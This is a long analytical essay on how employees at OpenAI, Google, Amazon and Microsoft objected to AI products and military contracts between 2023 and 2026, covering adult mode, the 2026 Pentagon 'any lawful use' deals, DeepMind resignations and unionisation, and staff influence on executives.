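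OpenAI employees warned that the company's planned adult chatbot could lead to compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and people replacing human relationships with a chatbot. Some also asked what the product had to do with the company's mission to benefit humanity. One senior employee reportedly resigned over it, telling the Financial Times that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family", as quoted in Tech Edition's *OpenAI abandons plans for adult chatbot amid internal and investor concerns*.

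Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, also opposed the plan. The company dismissed her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, which she denied. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to any concern she had raised, TechSpot reports. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but colleagues who shared her doubts saw a prominent critic of the product lose her job.

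That same month, the expert council unanimously opposed adult mode, and one member said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it intended to launch the feature. By then it had missed its first launch date, in December 2025, and was aiming for the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* says that OpenAI confirmed a Financial Times report later that month that it had shelved the feature indefinitely to study the long-term effects of sexual conversations with chatbots. In September, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that there was still no launch date. The case counts as "delayed" because OpenAI has not said it has abandoned the feature.

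Staff objections are only one of several plausible reasons for the delay:

- The software that estimated users' ages had at times taken about 12 per cent of minors for adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so an error of that size could have let some 12 million of them in.
- Engineers found it hard to make the model produce erotica reliably without also producing illegal material, such as scenes of incest.
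- Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".
- The company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and the Federal Trade Commission was examining the effects of chatbots on children.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that the investors may have been decisive. The order of events is consistent with this, since OpenAI knew in January that its advisers and at least some of its employees were opposed, and still planned to launch. OpenAI was also cutting back more generally. It announced the end of Sora, its video app, in the same week, and *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP story, describes both decisions as part of an effort to drop peripheral projects.

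OpenAI cited internal concerns as one reason for the March postponement. It had some motive to say so, since it faced eight lawsuits over deaths and would have wanted to look careful. Staff opposition seems to have helped make a troubled, marginal product not worth defending, but it might well have failed against a product the company needed.

It is also hard to separate dissent from ordinary engineering here. An engineer who reports that the age check fails for one minor in eight is doing her job, but her report is a much stronger argument against launching than any statement about the company's mission. Executives can also accept it without admitting they were wrong to want the product.

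### Amazon: an objection to the pace itself

In late November 2025, Amazon employees criticised the company's overall approach to AI, rather than a single product, in an open letter to the chief executive, Andy Jassy. They expected its "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach to AI development" to damage democracy, jobs and the climate. They complained that Amazon's annual emissions had grown by about 35 per cent since 2019, despite its promise to reach net zero by 2040, and that it planned to spend $150 billion on data centres. They also described managers who raised output targets, shortened deadlines and pushed them to build AI tools for wasteful purposes.

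The letter makes three demands. Amazon should run all its data centres on new, local renewable energy. It should stop supplying AI for violence, surveillance and mass deportation. It should also set up working groups of non-managers with real authority over whether and how their part of the company used AI, and over any related layoffs. This last demand resembles the one that 1,400 Google employees made over Dragonfly. It would have been the most far-reaching of the three, because it would have let staff slow many decisions rather than one.

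Signatories gave their job titles but not their names. This made signing safer, and the list ranged from warehouse pickers and delivery drivers to principal engineers and a director in Amazon's cloud business. In total, 1,235 employees signed, and more than 4,000 people outside the company supported them. But Amazon employs about 1.53 million people, according to Fortune (2025), so fewer than one in a thousand had signed. Anonymity also made the list less of a threat, because Jassy could see that some principal engineers were unhappy, but not which ones or whether Amazon would struggle to replace them.

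*Amazon Employees Say Its AI Strategy Threatens Jobs and the Environment* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Amazon defended its investments in AI and in the climate. The company has announced nothing that would meet the letter's demands. In February 2026 it told investors it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year, far more than in 2025, with much of the money going to AI. The letter therefore counts as "no change". Because the letter did not focus on a particular launch that executives could postpone, they also had no small concession to offer.

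### Staff who wanted to move faster

Some Google employees complained instead that the company had been slow to bring AI to market. Bloomberg found that people on its product and engineering teams tended to blame its commitment to ethics for the delay. One former employee said that before the code red, engineers could hardly get access to Google's best models and would try out ideas on other companies' models instead. Gaurav Nemade, who had worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, welcomed the changes that competition from OpenAI had brought.

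Employees who wanted faster launches could also leave. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of the engineers behind Meena, quit in 2021 after Google declined to release the chatbot, the Wall Street Journal later reported, and they founded a rival, Character.AI. At the March 2023 meeting, executives were asked why Google had lost so many of the researchers who wrote its famous paper on the design behind modern chatbots. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought both men back. In Hirschman's terms, exit was working for the people who wanted Google to launch, but few safety reviewers could have commanded a similar price.

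Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, made the commercial case for speed in an internal email in March 2023. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to hold back over problems the company could fix after release. He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long run, and that its lead over competitors can be a matter of weeks.

Later events have not supported the claim that a lead of weeks would be decisive. Microsoft's chatbot launched about six weeks before Bard, but Bing remained a distant second to Google in search, and Google said in late 2025 that its Gemini app had 650 million monthly users. ChatGPT, however, launched nearly four months before Bard and still had more users than Gemini. Launching early may matter a good deal, but another month spent on the reviewers' objections seems unlikely to have ruined Google.

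Pichai offered a better argument at the March meeting, when he said that products like Bard improve as more people use them. Testers can't anticipate everything that millions of users will ask, and a limited release exposes faults that no internal review would find. Some Google employees also thought that Bard was already safer than its competitors, in which case a delay would have left people using less safe products. The argument's weakness is that users may discover a fault by being harmed by it, for example by following a chatbot's dangerous diving advice.

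### Objecting before a launch and after it

| Case | When staff objected | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | Before launch | Released it on 21 March 2023 | No change |
| GPT-4o update | Before launch | Released it, withdrew it within days, then changed its rules | New policy only |
| Adult mode | Before launch | Postponed it three times, the last time indefinitely | Delayed |
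| Copilot Designer | After launch | Blocked some prompts once the press had reported them | Altered |
| Amazon's use of AI | During the roll-out | Defended its plans | No change |

Before a launch, companies treated objections as predictions and weighed them against costs they considered certain. Suppose the makers of the invented health assistant expect a month's delay to cost $15 million, and testers think there is a one in five chance that wrong drug doses will cause a scandal costing $50 million. The expected loss from launching on time is then 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million, so executives who consider only money will launch. To change their minds, the testers would have to show that the risk was above 30 per cent. If the scandal begins a week after launch, the probability rises to nearly one, and the same executives will withdraw the product at once. They do so because they now have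 evidence that the testers could not give them in advance, not because they have become more responsive to staff.

This would explain why OpenAI overrode its testers on GPT-4o and then reversed the launch within days, and why Jones's objections had no effect until people outside Microsoft could see the pictures. The flaw in waiting is that the calculation counts patients who take the wrong dose only if their cases cause a scandal.

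Objections raised after a launch brought quicker but smaller changes. Microsoft blocked particular prompts and kept the product. Adult mode is the only case in the table where objections preceded a real delay, and there engineers, advisers and some investors all gave executives reasons to wait. That case may not be typical, since launches delayed quietly after a tester's complaint rarely make the news. Google kept its Meena chatbot from the public for at least two years, and most people learned why only after ChatGPT had made the decision look like a mistake.

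Whether employees object before a product is announced may matter as much as whether they object before it launches. Once Pichai had promised investors a product and Altman had promised users one, a delay meant publicly breaking those promises. Staff at both companies had their best chance to influence the decision before then, when most of them did not know there was anything to object to. OpenAI's 2025 rule addresses part of this problem, since testers who sense that something is wrong no longer need a metric to prove it. But the rule still depends on managers being willing to act on testers' judgement when a launch date is close.

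## The Pentagon agreements of 2026

In April 2026, eight years after the Maven petition, Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models for classified work. About a thousand employees signed a letter against the deal, but Google went ahead. OpenAI had faced a revolt over a similar agreement two months earlier and had promised to renegotiate parts of it.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

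AI companies usually attach conditions to their models, such as a ban on using them to build weapons. Early in 2026 the Defense Department pressed its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" instead, a term that lets a government customer use a model for any purpose the law permits. A Pentagon memo of 9 January gave contractors 180 days to agree, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay by Alex Turner, then a research scientist at the Google division that builds Gemini.

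Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already had a Pentagon contract that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic until the 27th to drop these limits, and the company refused. The journalist Beatrice Nolan reported that the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic sued, and a judge later called the label "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". At the end of April the military was still using Anthropic's models while the case went on, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

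OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Elon Musk's xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Google signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google did so by amending an existing contract. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced agreements with Google and six other companies within a week of Google's signing.

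The "lawful" limit still leaves room for mass surveillance of US citizens, even though the Fourth Amendment and several statutes seem to forbid it. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system assemble it into a detailed picture of someone's life. A model could legally do this for millions of people, while human analysts could do it for only a few.

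Google's contract says its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google cannot veto the government's operational decisions, and it must adjust its safety filters when the government asks. OpenAI kept full control of its safety systems, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, also found OpenAI's terms stricter, but warned that the company had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undo the assurances.

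There is a serious case for the Pentagon's position. Elected legislators make the law, and a commander who relies on software needs to know that its supplier won't withdraw it during an operation. Satya Nadella made a similar argument about elected governments when Microsoft's staff objected to the Army's headsets. The case is weaker because legislators had not yet decided what the military may do with AI. In late April, campaigners were still hoping to get safeguards into the annual defence policy bill. The argument also doesn't justify what the Pentagon did to Anthropic. A government that dislikes a supplier's conditions can buy from someone else, but the Pentagon also tried to stop other defence contractors from using Anthropic's products.

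### How Google dropped its weapons pledge

Google could accept the Pentagon's terms more easily because it had deleted the ban on weapons and certain kinds of surveillance from its AI Principles on 4 February 2025. According to The Next Web, the company cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement.

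Google replaced the ban with a judgement about whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its harms. Hassabis said in an interview after the change that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replied in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a shorter version of his essay, that Hassabis had announced the changes himself. Hassabis may have meant that Google still held the same values and had only stopped turning them into fixed prohibitions. But staff can check whether a company has broken a prohibition much more easily than they can check how executives have weighed benefits against harms. The privacy reviewers on Dragonfly had won by pointing to a rule that engineers had broken, but opponents of a military contract had no such rule to cite after February 2025.

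Some older promises survived. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology, according to Hassabis. In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner built his campaign around the people who had signed.

Google had meanwhile expanded its military work in stages. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a Gemini-based AI service for its staff. In March 2026 Google supplied AI agents for the department's three million personnel on unclassified systems, and the April deal extended its AI to classified networks. The Next Web reported that the employees who wrote to Pichai that month described a systematic pattern.

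### A campaign aimed at one executive

Turner gives the fullest account of the dissent at Google. He took part in it and lost, and he is angry at several of the people he describes. The signatures and press reports he cites are easier to confirm than his view of what executives privately did or failed to do.

In January 2026, after federal immigration officers had shot dead two people in Minneapolis, Turner began trying to get Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. He decided against a petition because Google had already ignored one on the subject. He doubted that executives would care if a hundred ordinary research engineers resigned, but thought they would care about losing a few people who were very hard to replace. In February he wrote to Dean, who had been at Google for 27 years, co-led the Gemini project and had publicly condemned one of the killings. Dean suggested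 emailing Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud, but none of the three replied.

The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic changed the campaign's target. On 26 February Turner posted in a DeepMind channel, urging Google to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google disapproved of organising through large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately about a petition. Within a day or two, about 250 people in DeepMind and Google's research division had signed. In Granovetter's terms, the colleagues who reacted had a low threshold for showing agreement, and Turner then asked them to do something riskier.

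The petition was addressed to Dean, not Pichai. Turner wanted Dean to know that staff would support him if he opposed a deal. The petition asked for limits close to Anthropic's, which protected only Americans from surveillance. Turner later regretted starting with such a small demand.

In early March, AI professionals from rival companies filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit, arguing as experts that the company's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Eighteen DeepMind employees signed, eight of them recruited by Turner. Dean, a senior Google executive, also signed, which put him publicly at odds with a company that had stayed silent. Turner also asked Google's lawyers to file a brief, arguing that the government could threaten Google next. Google did not file one, although Microsoft did.

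Turner then spent some of his holiday writing a 25-page proposal for how Google could negotiate. It included contract language that would prohibit targeting without human control and the profiling of whole populations, while still allowing uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body to advise on contracts, with two seats for Google Cloud. The body could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Executives could overrule it, but all of Google's AI staff would learn that they had done so in a yearly report. This was a more modest version of what 1,400 employees had requested over Dragonfly, since staff would learn about contested decisions but could not block them.

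Over lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. The senior staff never gave him one. Nobody is known to have argued that the proposal was unworkable, though Turner allows that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about.

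Senior managers had been telling him since March that Google's leaders cared about these issues too and wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal. He circulated a memo explaining why he thought the leaders would sign one. The managers may have believed what they told him, since they might not have known the state of the negotiations. But their reassurance gave anxious colleagues a reason to wait.

### The letter to Pichai

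The larger protest came on Monday 27 April, the day Google signed the deal. Organisers released a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600 signatories, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. The signatories argued that harmful uses on classified systems "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as quoted in Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026).

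The demand for a ban on all classified contracts was broader than Turner's. He signed the letter but disagreed with a total ban, because some classified work might be harmless or useful. The organisers reasoned that if nobody at Google can see how the military uses a model, nobody can enforce a narrower rule. A complete refusal would rule out defensive work that many signatories might have accepted, while a partial one would depend on the military's assurances.

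Google never announced the deal to its staff. Turner learned of it at 11:45 that night from a group on the messaging app Signal. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reported that the closest Google came to a notice was a line in that Monday's internal newsletter, in which Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, supported an emerging "consensus" on lawful use without mentioning a contract. The letter grew to about 1,000 signatures by early May, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously and said some colleagues still hadn't heard of the letter or the deal.

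### Management's answer

Walker replied to staff in a memo the next day. He wrote that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to a summary of a Financial Times story, *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. Google told employees that it "proudly" works with the US military and planned to continue. A spokesperson told Axios that Google remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

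This answer doesn't address the staff's main objection, which was that Google had signed a contract under which it couldn't prevent those uses or even find out about them. Staff didn't dispute that Google opposed the uses in principle.

Hassabis had defended working with governments more fully, arguing that AI companies have to do so if democratic values are to prevail. He had also told his biographer why he relied on influence inside Google instead of formal safeguards. He had once tried to place DeepMind under a semi-independent board, and when Pichai refused, he concluded that it was better to build trust and have a seat at the table when a safety question arose. Turner replied that Hassabis had held that seat throughout the negotiations and that staff had not gained one binding concession. The final text supports Turner. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but Google's terms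 were already weaker than OpenAI's.

Turner went further and guessed that Dean had never threatened to resign, reasoning that a threat would have put some binding limits in the contract. This inference is weak because it assumes that a threat would have worked, which is the question at issue. Dean might have objected strongly and been overruled. He has not said publicly what he told Pichai.

### A hesitant Pentagon and an abandoned drone contest

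The protests had some effect on the Pentagon. In March the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after its employees protested. The brief Dean and others had signed added to the concern. A former official said that some in the administration feared Google might agree to broad use and then "bow out again".

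This is good evidence that Maven still affected Google's reputation as a supplier eight years later. Turner also takes credit for some of the hesitation, since he had recruited Dean and nearly half of the Google employees who signed the brief. But the hesitation lasted only weeks, and it may have worked against the staff, because a company whose customer doubts its reliability has a reason to prove itself, perhaps by accepting weaker terms than its rivals obtained.

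Google also pulled out of a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, The Next Web reported at the time of the classified deal. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, and Turner accepted it as a sign that Google's reviewers could still stop some projects. There is no public evidence that the letter or the petition influenced the reviewers.

The reviewers could assess the drone project because it had a stated purpose, but a contract for any lawful purpose gives them nothing specific to assess. An officer could use the same model to translate a manual and to plan an air strike, and Google would know about neither. Some managers told staff that the Pentagon was getting only API access, meaning that its software would send requests to the model and receive answers. Turner guessed that the model would run on servers inside a secure military facility, in which case Google still couldn't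 read the requests.

The Google case counts as "no change" on the outcome scale. The company signed despite the objections and has announced no revision since.

### OpenAI's apology

OpenAI was in a more awkward position than Google because it had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, then signed its own deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Nolan reported that Sam Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

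The results of the renegotiation are less clear than the apology. In early May, Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain types of mass domestic surveillance, which Google's lacked. Nolan does not say whether OpenAI obtained that guarantee before or after the backlash. If it came afterwards, the case counts as "altered", but if it was there from the start, OpenAI gave its critics only an apology and a promise. OpenAI kept the contract either way, and in September The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked the company for AI designed to rarely refuse a request.

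Staff, customers and reporters all put pressure on OpenAI within a short time, so their effects are hard to separate. A comparison with Google helps a little. Hundreds of Google employees also objected, some of them senior, but customers did not mount a comparable boycott, the press paid less attention, and Google conceded nothing. Customers and bad publicity therefore probably mattered at OpenAI, and staff dissent alone might not have been enough. ChatGPT users can switch to a rival in minutes, and Anthropic had just given them a reason to. Boycotting Google is much harder for people who rely on it for email, phone software and search.

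Altman also had to explain a contradiction that Google did not face, because he had endorsed Anthropic's limits days earlier, whereas Google had dropped its weapons pledge a year before. OpenAI signed first and drew most of the public anger, and the DeepMind researcher suspected that Google was hoping people had "moved on" by April. Even if customers forced OpenAI's apology, its staff may have influenced the choice of remedy, because employees who understand the models and the contract are better placed than boycotting customers to identify which terms need changing.

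### 2018 and 2026 compared

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $15 million to Google over 18 months | Up to $200 million |
| Signatures | Over 4,000, about 5 per cent of staff | About 1,000, roughly half a per cent |
| Rivals | Several wanted the work | Most had accepted similar terms |
| Risk of refusing | Lost military sales | Lost sales and possible government retaliation |
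| What staff could learn | The software's purpose and some of its features | Almost nothing about classified uses |

The larger contract may not fully explain why Google kept its Pentagon business in 2026 after giving up Maven in 2018. Reuters reported that the Pentagon's deals with the big AI laboratories were worth up to $200 million each, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. That maximum comes to about $1,100 for each Google employee, compared with less than $200 for Maven. But in 2018 Google's sales staff had expected spending on Maven to grow to $250 million a year, so the business Google gave up may have been worth as much as the business it kept.

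Rivals' willingness to accept similar terms mattered more. Google could tell its critics that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all done so. Turner conceded that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon whatever Google did, but he thought an early refusal by Google might still have helped form a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google would have had to refuse before OpenAI signed, which happened one day after Turner's first post about the ultimatum.

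In 2026 Google faced a new kind of threat from the government. In 2018 officials had complained that Google was an unreliable partner, but they did not try to damage its other business. By April 2026 Google had watched the Pentagon try to damage Anthropic's, and it was also fighting the government over its alleged monopolies. Collins, in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, presents the deal as Google's way of avoiding Anthropic's fate. But fear can't be the whole explanation. Turner's February post, written before the Pentagon had carried out its threat, cited reports that Google had already agreed to "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work and was close to a classified deal. Google had also dropped its weapons pledge a year earlier. Executives seem to have wanted this business anyway, and the treatment of Anthropic gave them another reason to accept the Pentagon's terms.

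### Who still has leverage

Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers. She said companies wanted to move money into AI and thought it might even replace engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher agreed that automation had made it harder to mount the kind of resistance that ended Google's part in Maven. This is plausible for most of the workforce, because an engineer who expects another round of layoffs risks more by signing, and executives worry less about losing her.

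The most sought-after AI researchers had rarely been in a stronger position. In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Google had been paying some staff large retention bonuses, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Employees attributed the departures mainly to rivals' offers, frustration at falling behind, and the chance of getting rich when OpenAI and Anthropic went public. The researchers with the most leverage were using it mostly for purposes other than objecting to military work.

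Turner had anticipated part of this problem. He wanted one indispensable person to threaten to resign, and he distrusted larger groups because Google could break them up. Suppose five senior researchers agree to leave together if Google signs. If two of them accept $15 million each from Google to stay, the other three must decide whether to leave without them, and one may have agreed only because four others had. If that person backs out, the remaining two may do the same, which is Granovetter's chain of thresholds in reverse. Google can end the threat this way without persuading everyone.

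The fall in signatures, from about 5 per cent of staff to half a per cent, probably overstates the loss of support. The Maven organisers had about three months, large mailing lists and a weekly meeting where they could keep raising the subject. By 2026 Google had closed or narrowed many of those forums. The 2026 organisers released their letter on the day of the signing, and some employees who might have signed it had never heard of it. Nobody can tell how much opposition the thousand signatures reflect, but it could be as much as several thousand would have reflected in 2018.

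Secrecy limited what staff could learn even after the deal became public. In 2018 they discovered that Maven's software labelled objects in drone footage, and they could argue about how those labels were used. In 2026 they knew only that the military could use Gemini for anything legal. The DeepMind researcher said that current language models are too slow and too large to run on a drone, and worried mainly about the precedent for more capable systems. That concern is reasonable, but it is harder to rally people against a precedent than against a known weapon. Even a leak of the contract would not show staff how the military uses the model, because those records would be classified.

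Outside experts also gave staff less support than they had over Maven, when more than 700 academics backed the petition. In February 2026 Turner asked Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to help mobilise the field. By Turner's account, Russell agreed on stage that his association would poll its members on a statement supporting AI companies against government coercion, but neither the poll nor the statement appeared. The association's director gave Turner several reasons, including that Anthropic had already made its position clear.

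### Resignations and a union

Some employees decided to leave, but several others criticised the deal openly and stayed. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there and called the contract's limits "meaningless weasel words".

Turner left on 9 June without another job. René Mayrhofer, who had joined Google in 2017 to direct Android security, also resigned that month. He called himself a pacifist and wrote to colleagues that Google's management had "lost its moral compass". Like many of Turner's colleagues, he objected to the process as well as the decision, complaining that top managers had settled the matter without internal debate, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). He agreed to stay until the end of August but refused to work on any AI system that the deal might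 cover.

On 5 August Google announced that Dean was leaving and that Hassabis would hand over daily control of DeepMind and become its chairman. Turner, who had criticised Dean for staying, updated his essay to say that Dean had honoured his 2018 pledge, but noted that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Dean was leaving for a new company in which Google would invest. Google's willingness to invest makes it less likely that he left mainly because of a quarrel over the Pentagon deal, so his exit shouldn't count as a protest.

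Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, took the longest to leave. She worked on using AI to save electricity and had first objected to Project Nimbus, the cloud contract with Israel. In 2025 she asked to discuss it at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she then posted news stories in internal channels and that Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language. She signed the April letter. The day after the deal became public she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, and she formally resigned on 20 October. In her farewell letter she urged colleagues to "stay human", according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She spoke to the press despite a non-disparagement agreement.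 Two weeks later, Google said it would not enforce the agreement against former UK staff who criticised the company.

Google lost experienced people in these departures, but they left one at a time over more than four months, after the company had signed. A threat to resign in March could have given Google a reason not to sign, while a resignation in June could only express disapproval or perhaps make executives more cautious about the next contract.

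DeepMind staff in London tried to build a more lasting source of pressure. On 5 May they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) described this as a bid to form the first union at a leading AI laboratory. The staff wanted to end the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries. Their effort began when Google deleted its weapons pledge in February 2025, and the Pentagon deal finally prompted the request. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. By August the two sides disagreed about which employees the unions would represent.

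Recognition might not give staff the say they want. If a British union wins recognition through the statutory process, the employer has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but not over its choice of customers. A recognised union could still contact its members without using Google's channels, whereas Turner had to find his supporters by reading the names of people who had left heart reactions. The union could also organise a lawful strike over pay or hours.

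## Staff pressure over safety at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

DeepMind's London staff were trying to build the kind of leverage that OpenAI's employees used in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave together unless the board brought back the chief executive it had dismissed. The board gave way within days. OpenAI's employees were not objecting to a product, however. When people at OpenAI and Anthropic argued openly about safety in 2026, far fewer were willing to risk their jobs.

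### The letter that brought Altman back

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. The directors had come to distrust him, partly over safety. In the winter of 2022 he told them that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who sat on the board, had also questioned whether Altman was suited to the job, according to later reports cited in Fortune (2025).

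The board never persuaded the staff, and about 95 per cent of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, whom Fortune (2023) describes as more friendly to investors, replaced Sutskever, Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley.

Microsoft made the threat to resign much more believable. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI, and the head of Salesforce offered to match any employee's pay. People who threaten to resign usually risk their income and can't be sure that colleagues will follow. Microsoft's guarantee removed the risk to income and much of the uncertainty about colleagues, since signatories could expect to keep a salary and go on working with the same people. In Granovetter's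 terms, it lowered almost everyone's threshold for joining at once. After several hundred people had signed, refusing was probably more conspicuous than signing.

Employees also had a financial reason to sign the letter. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Suppose an engineer held shares worth $2 million at the planned price and thought OpenAI would be worth half as much without Altman. She would have expected to lose $1 million, and signing the letter was a way to try to get it back. An engineer who wants to delay a profitable model has a financial reason not to protest, because a successful protest may reduce the value of her shares.

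Many signatories may have sincerely believed that the board was endangering OpenAI's mission, and a sudden move to Microsoft would hardly have made the work safer. But the letter reversed a decision by the one body with formal power to overrule the chief executive, and it removed some of the directors who had tried to use that power. It is strong evidence of what AI researchers can do when their money, their loyalties and a rival employer's interests all favor the same outcome, but very little evidence of whether they could stop a launch, where their financial interests, at least, would usually favor going ahead.

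### Brockman's donations to Leading the Future

In spring 2026, soon after the revolt over OpenAI's Pentagon contract, staff took up a political dispute involving Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports politicians of both parties who favour light regulation of AI. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) described Leading the Future at its launch as a $100 million network. Gizmodo reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, each gave it $12.5 million in 2025.

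Brockman said the donations were personal. Some employees saw them as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, and they took their concerns to the company's global affairs team. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC, according to an employee cited in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

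OpenAI answered on 1 June with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which stated that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, did not direct Leading the Future, and let no outside group speak for it. The statement also criticised "astroturfing", the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a popular one. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview that day, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026), which is based on internal Slack messages.

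Some of the critics welcomed the statement, including Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, who said he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. His colleague Shantanu Jain thought the statement was useful because staff could now show it to congressional aides. But it did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. The director of an affiliated group, Build American AI, had also told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders and that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had funded the network.

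Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He and his wife had no plans to give more "at this time". Leading the Future had expected another $25 million from them. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, notes that Brockman never announced the change, which the press reported only at the end of September.

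His message is unusually direct evidence of staff influence, because Brockman named the effect on his colleagues, whereas executives who change course after a protest usually give another reason. But he was writing to those colleagues and had some reason to tell them what they wanted to hear. Leading the Future had said in February that the second donation would arrive by the end of March, so it was already more than a month late when staff met Lehane. Brockman may have been having doubts before then, or may have heard complaints earlier in the year. The word "forced" in Lovely's headline is probably a little too strong.

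*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported in July that seven employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules. They gave an average of about $30,000 each, but the total was less than 1 per cent of what the Brockmans had given to the other side. Guardrails Alliance attributed Brockman's reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Leading the Future could manage without him because it had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

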